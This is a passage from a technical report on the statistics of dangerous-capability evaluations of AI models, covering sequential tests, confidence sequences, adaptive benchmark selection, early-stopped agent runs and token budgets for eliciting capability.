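How much this matters depends on how many models are borderline. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) found that more than 11 percent of the 880 measured dimensions in a manufacturing dataset were close to the approval threshold. The share could easily be higher for AI models, because developers test hardest when they think a threshold is near, and because several models in a row may fall inside the indifference zone if ability rises gradually.

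### How exams use the test

Pass-or-fail exams have used Wald's test for decades. Eggen (2008), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*, credits Ferguson with the first basic application, in 1969, which treated all questions as equally hard. Starting in 1983, Mark Reckase and others combined Wald's test with item response theory, so that the evidence from each answer depends on how hard the question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The indifference zone is then a range of abilities around the pass mark, as in the example above.

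Eggen simulated 5,000 candidates taking an adult education exam, with a bank of 250 mathematics questions and a maximum of 25 per candidate. With both error rates set at 5 percent, doubling the width of the indifference zone cut the average test from 23 questions to 11. The share of correct decisions fell only from 95.8 to 95.2 percent. A wide zone causes few extra wrong decisions when most candidates are far from the pass mark, but it would cause more in a danger evaluation if most of the models tested were borderline.

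Eggen also describes running two of these tests on the same answers to sort candidates into three groups. This would suit a framework with two levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. In the simulations, targeting each question at the nearer of the two pass marks, rather than at the region around both, shortened the exam by about two questions.

*A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) lists two alternatives to Wald's test for ending an exam. One is to stop when a confidence interval for ability no longer contains the pass mark, and the other is to use Bayesian decision theory. *Comparison of SPRT and Sequential Bayes Procedures for Classifying Examinees* (Spray and Reckase, 1996) found that, under the conditions studied, Wald's test needed fewer questions than a Bayesian procedure with matched error rates. That favours Wald's test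 when the error rates are already settled, but Bayesian decision theory is more useful for working out what they should be.

### Weighing the cost of each error

A Bayesian analysis accounts for how likely a crossing was before testing began, which Wald's test does not. The evaluator multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If the only possible abilities are 3 and 5, a lead of three successes raises the probability of ability 5 from 50 percent to about 95 percent, or from 10 percent to only 69 percent.

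As with safety margins, the evaluator then chooses the verdict with the lower expected loss. *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory* (Rudner, 2009) evaluated this approach for exams. If runs cost money, the evaluator continues only while further testing is worth the cost. For two hypotheses, this rule is Wald's test, with boundaries that depend on the losses and the cost of runs instead of on chosen error rates.

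The calculation also works in reverse, giving the error costs that would justify a pair of boundaries. With even prior odds, the boundaries of three and five are the best choice if a false alarm costs as much as 40 to 90 runs and a miss costs as much as 200 to 500. At $1,000 per run, a miss would cost at most $500,000, far less than a disastrous cyberattack would.

If a miss costs $100 million, the lower boundary should be eleven more failures than successes. The average test for a model of ability 3 would then take 22 runs instead of 10. Each extra failure required cuts the miss rate by a factor of about 2.7 and adds only about two runs, so on paper a miss rate far below 1 percent takes little extra testing. The calculated rate at eleven would be about 1 in 60,000, but that figure is credible only if the task difficulties are right, the runs are independent and the model is performing at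 its best.

### What a few runs can establish

Many evaluators run a model a fixed number of times and report how often it succeeded. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in 10 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is 26 percent. So after 10 failures in 10 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 runs support a true rate of at least 78 percent, at the same confidence.

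On different 16-hour tasks with a discrimination of 1, those results imply an ability of at most 2.9 and at least 5.3, respectively, so either would show whether the model's ability is above or below a cut point of 4. Neither would establish much if even rare successes are dangerous. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten runs, yet an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It takes 59 straight failures to show that the success rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent.

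Testing also takes many runs when an agent's success rate is close to the required rate. In an example from Bhardwaj, an agent must succeed in at least 85 percent of runs and succeeds in 90 percent. The verdict is still inconclusive after 100 runs and becomes a pass at 200.

### Confidence sequences

The bounds of 26 and 78 percent hold only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. A confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every run, doesn't have that condition. The chance that even one of its intervals excludes the true value is at most 5 percent, so the guarantee holds whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this and applies the idea to benchmarks.

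The guarantee can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning the $1 into $20 is at most 5 percent, however long the gambler plays. An evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches $20. A confidence sequence contains every success rate that the evaluator has not yet rejected in this way.

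Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use such bets to decide whether a language model is among the top few in a group. This ranking question has a yes-or-no answer, as a threshold question does, and in both cases the procedure may never stop if the model is exactly at the cutoff. For an absolute limit, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing once a confidence sequence for a model's error rate lies entirely above or below the limit. An evaluator could do the same with a model's success rate on tasks at the cut point.

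This freedom requires extra runs. With one standard construction, which spreads the bets evenly over all possible success rates, ten straight failures rule out only true rates above 42 percent, compared with 26 percent in a test of fixed length. Lowering that limit to 26 percent takes about 20 straight failures. Ruling out a 50 percent success rate takes eight straight failures, compared with five in a fixed-length test.

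Wald's test is better if the evaluator can name two abilities to separate and wants to limit both kinds of error. Ho and Thomas point out that a confidence sequence doesn't guarantee any particular chance of detecting a real effect. A confidence sequence is more useful when testing may end for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a release date, or when outsiders want to follow the evidence as it comes in.

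### Variation between runs and between tasks

All of these calculations assume independent runs, but repeated runs on one task are far from independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs by a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Chance variation between runs of the same task accounted for 34 percent of the variance that independent runs would have produced. The other two-thirds came from differences between tasks, close to the share estimated earlier for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

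Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula for combining the two sources. If an evaluator runs each of *M* randomly chosen tasks *N* times, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + σ²/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² is the variance between tasks and σ² is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. For the coding agent, τ² is about 0.10 and σ² about 0.05. One run on each of eight tasks gives a standard error of 14 percentage points, while eight runs on one task give 33. Even an unlimited number of runs on that one task would leave 32.

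This can make a sequential test much less reliable. Suppose a model of ability 5 succeeds on 73 percent of 16-hour tasks overall, but for two-thirds of the tasks, it either always succeeds or always fails on each one. It then always fails on about 18 percent of 16-hour tasks. An evaluator who picks one of those tasks and runs it repeatedly will see five straight failures and clear the model, so the miss rate is about 18 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

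Using a fresh task for every run solves the problem, provided the tasks are a random sample of those that matter. Milletarì and Kundu caution that related or deliberately chosen tasks may need a different analysis, and that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix. A search that might take 20 runs needs about 20 different tasks near the cut point, more than many task banks contain. With fewer tasks, the evaluator can repeat each one but should include the correlation between repeated runs in the analysis, which will often make the verdict inconclusive.

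Repeated runs are still useful for comparing two models on the same benchmark, because averaging them reduces noise in the scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found, from 60,000 agent runs on a set of software engineering tasks, that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Averaging also helps if experts have defined the threshold as the ability to do certain named tasks, because the evaluator then doesn't need to generalise to others.

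### Who should set the error rates?

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left it to the investigator to decide which risks of a wrong decision were acceptable. That works well for a factory that suffers the consequences of both kinds of mistake. For an AI developer, a false alarm mostly hurts the developer itself, through delayed releases and extra security, while a miss mainly harms other people. A regulator has the opposite incentive, since the public will blame it for a disaster but may never notice the benefits lost to a needless delay.

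A developer might therefore reverse the error rates in the example, allowing a 1 percent false alarm rate and a 10 percent miss rate. A verdict of "crossed" would then require five more successes than failures, and "below" would require only three more failures than successes. After three straight failures, the developer would clear a model that the regulator would keep testing, though both could honestly report using Wald's test on the same tasks. For a model exactly at the cut point, the chance of being cleared would rise from 37 to 63 percent.

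A regulator, or another body independent of the developer, could reasonably set the maximum miss rate and let the developer choose the false alarm rate. The developer could then reduce false alarms by paying for more runs, without exposing anyone else to more risk. The regulator would also have to set the test's maximum length and the default verdict, or the developer could make the test so short that most models passed by default.

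Car safety offers a partial precedent for basing such limits on public data. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues work through an example from an international standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). In the example, an automatic system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Even in car safety, they write, there is no widely accepted agreement on how much testing is required. AI evaluators have a harder problem because there are no accident statistics for AI-assisted catastrophes.

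Whoever sets the rates should fix them before the first run, as with the cut point. The stopping rule also has to cover repeat tests. If a developer may retest a model after a "crossed" verdict and keep only the latest result, a model exactly at the cut point has a 76 percent chance of passing at least one of three tests, even with the regulator's boundaries. This repeats the peeking problem with whole tests instead of single runs. To prevent it, the evaluator should include all the model's earlier results in any retest.

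## What adaptive testing has saved on language models and agents

Researchers mostly test adaptive methods on AI models by replay. They first collect every model's result on every task. A selection rule then picks tasks one at a time, and the researchers look up each stored result instead of running the task again. They leave some models out of the calibration, treat them as new models, and check how closely the short test reproduces their scores or ranking on the full benchmark. Replaying stored results takes little compute, so researchers can compare many rules on the same data.

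The saving from adaptivity has to be measured against a random sample of questions, because a random sample can already be much shorter than the full benchmark. If a benchmark has 5,600 questions, a random 100 of them estimate a model's score with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, using 98 percent fewer questions. An adaptive test that does equally well with 50 questions uses 99 percent fewer than the full benchmark but only 50 percent fewer than the random sample.

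### General question sets

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested adaptive selection on models that were still in training. They fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six question sets, using the results of 102 language models. They then tested copies of six other models, saved at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, picks the question with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate.

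Two of the measures they used to judge the results matter most here. The first was whether a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The second was how much the score fluctuated between successive checkpoints of a model in training, since such a model should improve fairly steadily. To separate the effect of choosing questions from that of scoring them, they also tried random questions scored with item response theory.

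| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Variation between copies, 10 questions | Variation between copies, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, item response theory | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, item response theory | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 10 questions, better scoring accounts for more than half of the improvement in rank error. With 500, choosing questions adaptively hardly affects rank error but still more than halves the variation. A steadier score is useful in a threshold search, but it can still be consistently one step too low.

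Adaptive choice also avoided faulty questions. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, a random test of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, while an adaptive one contained 0.01. Strong models are marked wrong on such questions about as often as weak ones, so the questions have low estimated discrimination and the rule rarely selects them. Agent tasks with broken graders should show the same pattern if enough models have attempted them.

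Hofmann and colleagues also warn that a model stronger than all the calibration models soon reaches the questions that none of those models answered correctly. The calibration data don't show which of these questions are harder, so the test has no good basis for selecting among them.

Most of these experiments used tests of fixed length, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the length vary in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their system, ATLAS, asks between 30 and 500 questions, and within that range it stops once the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a set limit. They calibrated it on public results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a set of 5,600 questions about everyday situations, ATLAS used 41 questions on average at its strictest limit. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole set by an average of 0.157, on a scale where most models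 lie between −3 and 3. Estimates from 100 randomly chosen questions differed by an average of 0.240.

ATLAS's advantage over the random test nearly disappears when the same results are expressed as percentages correct. The average error on HellaSwag was 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random test. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the random test was slightly better, at 2.1 points against 2.3. ATLAS used fewer than half as many questions as the random test in both cases, but that reduction is closer to a factor of two than to the more than 100-fold difference between 41 questions and 5,600.

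The standard error used to decide when to stop also seems to have been too small. A true standard error of 0.1, the strictest limit, would give an average error of about 0.08. The average error was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but about twice the expected figure on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande (a set of pronoun puzzles). Tests on those two averaged only 41 and 70 questions, so few can have run to the 500-question maximum without reaching the limit. The calculated standard error was therefore too small for at least some models. Overestimated discriminations would have this effect, and in a threshold search they would end the test too soon.

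Errors also grew on newer models. Li and colleagues used a set of science questions to calibrate ATLAS on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested it on 322 later ones. The average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Danger evaluations nearly always test newer models, so 0.126 is the relevant figure.

A threshold search may also have to predict results on tasks that the model hasn't attempted, because the most realistic tasks cost too much to run often. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of prediction with WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The researchers used a statistical model that assigned each AI model a score for general ability and scores for several narrower abilities. In each trial, they calibrated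 it on 55 models and tested the other 10.

Sixteen adaptively chosen questions were enough to predict a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Using 128 questions, eight times as many, only lowered the error to below 6. Part of the remaining error is chance variation in the held-out questions, and part presumably reflects strengths and weaknesses specific to each task. More questions about other subjects can't remove either part. This is a serious limitation for danger thresholds, where the worry is often that a model is unusually good at one thing.

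The study's most useful result for evaluators is that dividing each question's expected information by its expected token use reduced the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Token use varied widely, and one kind of question about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. Just picking the questions that used the fewest tokens did not work well. Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from their main analysis. Danger evaluations now mostly concern these models, and their token use is harder to predict.

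### Safety question sets

Most safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas dangerous capability evaluations measure what it can do. One safety benchmark that does measure capability is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to this set and five others, with results from 29 to 82 models on each. For each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models, ranked them with a short test, and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

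The table shows how many adaptive questions it took for agreement to first reach 0.90, and the agreement a random test of the same length achieved. The last column is the spread of the questions' discriminations (their standard deviation divided by their average).

| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions for 0.90 | Agreement of a random test that long | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
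| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 (at about 3,000) | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, 38 random questions reached 0.93. The benchmark is so repetitive that random selection also saves more than 99 percent of the questions. On the biology set, the one closest to a dangerous capability, 78 adaptive questions reached 0.90 and 78 random ones reached 0.86. Random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

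An agreement of 0.90 is also a looser standard than it sounds. If first place trades with second in a ranking of ten models, third with fourth, and so on down the list, every model is in the wrong place, but the correlation is still 0.94.

### When choosing questions pays

Spagliardi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by how much the questions vary in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate models. If a few questions separate models sharply and most barely do, a random test will usually miss those few, while an adaptive test selects them first. If all the questions are about equally informative, choosing among them helps little. The advantage also fades as the test gets longer, because the adaptive test uses up the best questions and the random test begins to include them by chance. On AIR-Bench, the two methods performed nearly equally well at about 50 questions.

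They call the spread a rule of thumb, and three of the six benchmarks fit it badly. SimpleSafety has the smallest spread, but adaptive selection produced a large gain there. HarmBench has a moderate spread and showed no gain. SafetyBench has one of the largest spreads, but adaptive selection helped only in very short tests.

Poor calibration may explain the adaptive test's weak result on SafetyBench. Only 29 models had results on the benchmark, and the researchers held out ten, which left 19 for estimating the discriminations of 11,435 questions. Many of the highest estimates were probably flukes, and the selection rule would have favoured those questions. In support of this, a fixed set that took questions evenly from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91 at the length where the adaptive test reached 0.82, so forcing some variety on the selection fixed much of the problem. A large spread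 in estimated discriminations can therefore mean either that some questions are excellent or that the calibration is poor.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this problem in a larger study, with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and selected the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in the other half. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so they carried roughly 8 percent of the information estimated from the first half. Adding a prior on discrimination raised the share of discrimination kept to 68 percent, but about half of the estimated information was still missing.

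With that correction in place, adaptive selection worked well in short tests. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones and ranked the models with an agreement of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97 to 99 percent fewer questions than the full benchmarks. If the error of a random test shrinks with the square root of its length, ten adaptive questions were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. At 25 questions, the reduction in error had shrunk to between 4 and 21 percent, and at 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

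HarmBench was one of the three successes, but Spagliardi and colleagues found no gain on it. The two studies used different numbers of models, versions of the benchmark and measures of success, and the prior on discrimination may also have helped. Their disagreement on a well-known benchmark is a reason to check whether adaptive selection helps on each new item bank.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single ability explained only 47 percent of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77 percent. The three were roughly strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution where harm depends on context. They caution that reproducing a benchmark's results with a shorter test doesn't establish that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, and this caution also applies to capability tests.

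### Agent tasks

Adaptive testing could save more on agent tasks, where each run is expensive, but there is much less data to calibrate it with. Agent benchmarks typically have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and few agents have attempted them all. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the cost of running agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The median cost of running one agent through a 50-task version of SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs, was $163. A single task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the agent. The most expensive run through GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, cost $2,829.

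Ndzomga's remedy is a fixed selection of tasks rather than an adaptive one. The evaluator keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents have solved, on the reasoning that tasks with near-even odds of success are the most informative. Across seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and still ranked agents well. On the SWE-bench tasks, its average agreement with the ranking from the full benchmark was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for random selections of the same size. But random selection was riskier. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the worst random draw scored 0.54, while the filter averaged 0.92.

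Short tests predicted agents' rankings much better than their scores. The best short tests explained 90 percent of the variation in scores on the full test when the new agent used a familiar scaffold, but only 65 percent when the scaffold was new. Ranking agreement barely fell, from 0.95 to 0.92. Ndzomga concludes that the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. A claim that a model has reached a danger threshold is a claim about absolute capability.

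The filter also discards the hardest tasks, which is a drawback for a threshold search. Discarding them makes sense for a leaderboard, because a task that every agent fails can't help to rank them, and selecting only the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings of any method in the study. But a danger threshold usually lies above what earlier models could do, so the filter would remove the tasks that represent it, which most or all earlier agents failed. If a new model fails those tasks too, that is useful evidence that it is below the threshold, and if it solves them, that may be the most important result of the whole evaluation.

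Calibration requires substantial testing here too. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents have to attempt the full benchmark before the selection is reliable, and closer to fifteen before it is stable. If calibration takes ten full runs and each later test uses 58 percent fewer tasks, the median reduction, it takes about 17 later tests to save as many tasks as calibration used, and the benchmark may be obsolete by then. This calculation doesn't apply if the full runs were worth doing anyway.

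Testing one system repeatedly as it changes produces far more past data. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools, and checked it against 519 questions, which took about three hours each time. The study used 574 past runs of this benchmark over 52 days. It calibrated the methods on the earlier half and tested them on the later half, so they had to predict later runs from earlier ones, as they would in practice. The table shows the average error in the agent's pass rate, in percentage points.

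| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set, spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, assuming one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, assuming several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing was the most accurate method, but only with a statistical model that allowed for several abilities. The simpler version did no better than random selection at 100 questions and much worse at 50, where its error was 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for random selection. A few questions of medium difficulty are probably a poor guide to performance on a benchmark that draws on several skills. This may be a problem for danger evaluations, which are often limited to 50 agent runs or fewer and have little data for estimating several abilities.

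Another method was to skip any question that had almost always produced the same result in the past week and reuse that result. This was the least accurate approach at most test lengths. It would be worse in a danger evaluation, where the point is to find out whether the model can now complete tasks it used to fail.

In the end the agent's developers adopted the fixed sets. Their advantages include a predictable cost and the ability to launch every question at once. They also worked without recalibration on 299 runs by five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection.

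Running all the tasks at once saves even more time when runs are long. If an agent takes ten hours to attack a simulated network, 20 runs take more than eight days in sequence but only ten hours in parallel. An evaluator with a release deadline may prefer to spend more and finish sooner. Choosing tasks in batches of four or five keeps most of the benefit of stopping early and cuts the wait to at most 50 hours.

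### Ending a run before it finishes

An evaluator can also save money within a run. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained programs to predict from an agent's actions so far whether it would succeed. In one example, an agent repairing a software library made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23 and spent the rest of its 45 steps checking. Failures can also be visible early, for instance when an agent keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error.

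EarlyEval uses one program to predict an agent's success and another to predict its failure. After every step, both make predictions from features such as the number of edits, the errors so far, the text of recent actions and, where a reference solution exists, its overlap with the agent's work. If either program's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the prediction as the result. The training data came from more than 21,000 recorded runs on three benchmarks, and each test used an agent whose runs were excluded from training.

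On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, EarlyEval ended about 35 percent of runs early, and 95 percent of its predictions were right. This saved 26 percent of the steps and about 30 percent of the tokens. An agent's success rate shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents agreed almost perfectly with the original, at 0.991. On the other two benchmarks, which cover command-line work and the use of software tools, EarlyEval saved 13 to 25 percent of the steps, and success rates shifted by up to about two percentage points on average.

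These savings are modest compared with those from running fewer tasks, but the two can be combined. In a threshold search, however, wrongly predicted failures could do more harm than the averages suggest, because the failure predictor learns from earlier agents. A more capable model may recover from situations in which those agents always got stuck, and this persistence is part of what makes an agent dangerous.

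Suppose the predictor wrongly ends one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. A model one step above the cut point would appear to succeed on 66 percent of tasks at the cut point instead of 73 percent. In the earlier example of Wald's test, with boundaries of three and five, the chance of missing this model would rise from 0.6 percent to about 3 percent. The evaluator can limit this error by continuing a random sample of the runs predicted to fail and counting how many succeed. Ending a run after the grader has confirmed a success does not create this risk.

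### Finding a good agent cheaply

Successive halving saves money by dropping candidates instead of tasks. The evaluator gives every candidate a small budget, eliminates the weaker half, divides the next round's budget among the survivors, and repeats. With 32 agents and $320 per round, each agent gets $10 in the first round, $20 in the second and $160 in the fifth, when two are left.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, replayed successive halving and several other methods on results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, imagining a team that wants the most accurate agent it can afford. On SWE-bench, successive halving met their target at 6.6 percent of the cost of running every agent on every task. It was the cheapest on six of seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh.

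The target was lenient. A choice counted as correct if the agent was affordable and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. The method had to choose correctly 80 percent of the time. On SWE-bench, with only 48 tasks, an agent that scored 14.6 points below the leader could still count as correct. On two of the seven benchmarks, the data could not separate any two agents, so every affordable choice counted as correct. The main result also assumes that the evaluator knows the cost of each run in advance. The method's advantage shrank without that knowledge, and also when only the single best agent counted as correct.

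Locatelli and colleagues call this a contest, whereas a danger threshold is an exam. Successive halving drops candidates for being weaker than the others, and may do so after very few runs, so being dropped doesn't show that a candidate is safe. The method could still help an evaluator choose how to test a model. Given 16 combinations of prompts and tools for the same model, the evaluator could use it to find a strong combination, then test the model at the cut point with that combination on fresh tasks. Fresh tasks are necessary because the winning combination's score is usually due partly to luck.

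### What a test of threshold detection would measure

Nearly all of these experiments measure success by agreement with a full benchmark's score or ranking. A short test can rank models correctly and still fail completely at a threshold. If it placed every model one step too low, the ranking would be perfect, but the evaluator would clear every model that had crossed the threshold by less than a step. This is a practical concern because, in the agent results, rankings held up much better than scores when the scaffold changed.

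Accurate scores are more relevant, but their value depends on how close the models are to the threshold. Suppose the developers of the data-analysis agent release a version only if it passes 80 percent of the full benchmark, and errors in the short tests are roughly normal. A version that would score 79 percent has about a 33 percent chance of passing a random test of 200 questions, and a 22 percent chance of passing the best adaptive one. For a version that would score 75 percent, the chances are about 1 percent and practically zero. Adaptive selection therefore improves the decision noticeably in the first case but hardly at all in the second, and an average error over all versions can't be used to tell which case is more common.

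She and Lin acknowledge this gap and recommend that future studies measure missed regressions (versions that got worse without the test showing it), false alarms, and agreement with decisions based on the full benchmark. Neither they nor any of the other studies of short tests measured these. Srinivasan and Menzies do score a decision, but it is which agent to buy. The closest precedent is Eggen's work on exams, which counted correct pass-or-fail decisions about simulated people.

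A proper trial of adaptive testing for danger thresholds would fix the cut point and the stopping rule before any results were seen. It would report misses and false alarms separately for models at several distances from the cut point, along with how much testing a verdict took on average and the share of tests that ran out of budget. It should also compare adaptive selection with tasks chosen at random from those of about the right difficulty, under the same stopping rule. Otherwise, savings from stopping early could be mistaken for savings from better task selection.

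The models should also be newer than the calibration data. A back-test could meet this condition without any dangerous model. The researcher would calibrate the tasks on models released before some date, set the cut point at a level that only later models reached, and check whether the adaptive test detected when they reached it. The time-based splits by Li and colleagues and Ndzomga come close to this, but they measure errors in scores and rankings. The leaderboard that Ndzomga used publishes every agent's result on every task, so a first back-test would need no new runs.

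Such a back-test would judge the short test against the full benchmark, which is itself uncertain because an agent's score on 48 tasks has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a short test always agrees perfectly with the full benchmark once it includes every question, however poorly the benchmark predicts anything else. They avoided this problem by predicting results on questions held back from the test, and a threshold study could do the same with tasks at the cut point. Stored results also come from one level of elicitation effort, so a replay can't show whether the agent would have completed a failed task with more attempts or better tools.

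The number of models is the hardest constraint. To show with 95 percent confidence that a procedure misses fewer than 5 percent of crossings, a researcher would need to test it on 59 models that had crossed the cut point and find no misses. Replaying the same few models with different tasks gives many more results but is weak evidence about the next model, which may be unlike all of them. Public leaderboards for question sets have enough models for such a study. Most agent benchmarks don't, although evaluators most need the savings on agent tasks.

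## How much effort to spend drawing out a capability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator put too little effort into drawing that ability out. To find out which, the evaluator has to put more effort into the same task and see whether the model then succeeds. The evaluator therefore has to choose a level of effort as well as a task for every test.

The way a run fails can suggest whether more tokens would help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models large token budgets on five benchmarks. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right. In those runs, 39 percent of the failures on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, happened because the model ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of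 software repairs, only about 1 percent did. Nearly all the other failed runs there ended because the model kept submitting much the same wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also treats wrong and unfinished answers as separate outcomes. More tokens might rescue an unfinished run, but a run that keeps repeating a wrong answer needs a fresh start or different tools.

Some failures come from the evaluation rather than the model. When METR (2026) investigated why agents had done unexpectedly badly on certain tasks, it found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Evaluators should therefore record how each run failed and under what conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without those conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

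### Larger token budgets

Tokens are the easiest form of effort to vary, and their effect is the best measured. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and Irregular, a security company, raised the token limits on their private cyberattack tasks, in AISI's case to 50 million per run. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so most of the expense comes from needing many tasks and several runs of each.

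AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the leading models. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

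A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Tasks at a danger threshold tend to be long, so a budget that is enough for most of a test suite can still be too small for those tasks.

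AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend in cyberattack ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon, and because a constant limit makes models comparable over time. Both are good reasons when the aim is to measure a trend, but a low score under the limit can't rule out that a model is dangerous.

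Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary widely. The table shows the gains McFadyen and colleagues found, in percentage points averaged over their models, from raising the budget above the usual published level, from letting the model submit more than one answer in a run, and from splitting the same total budget among ten shorter attempts and counting any success.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten shorter attempts |
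|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
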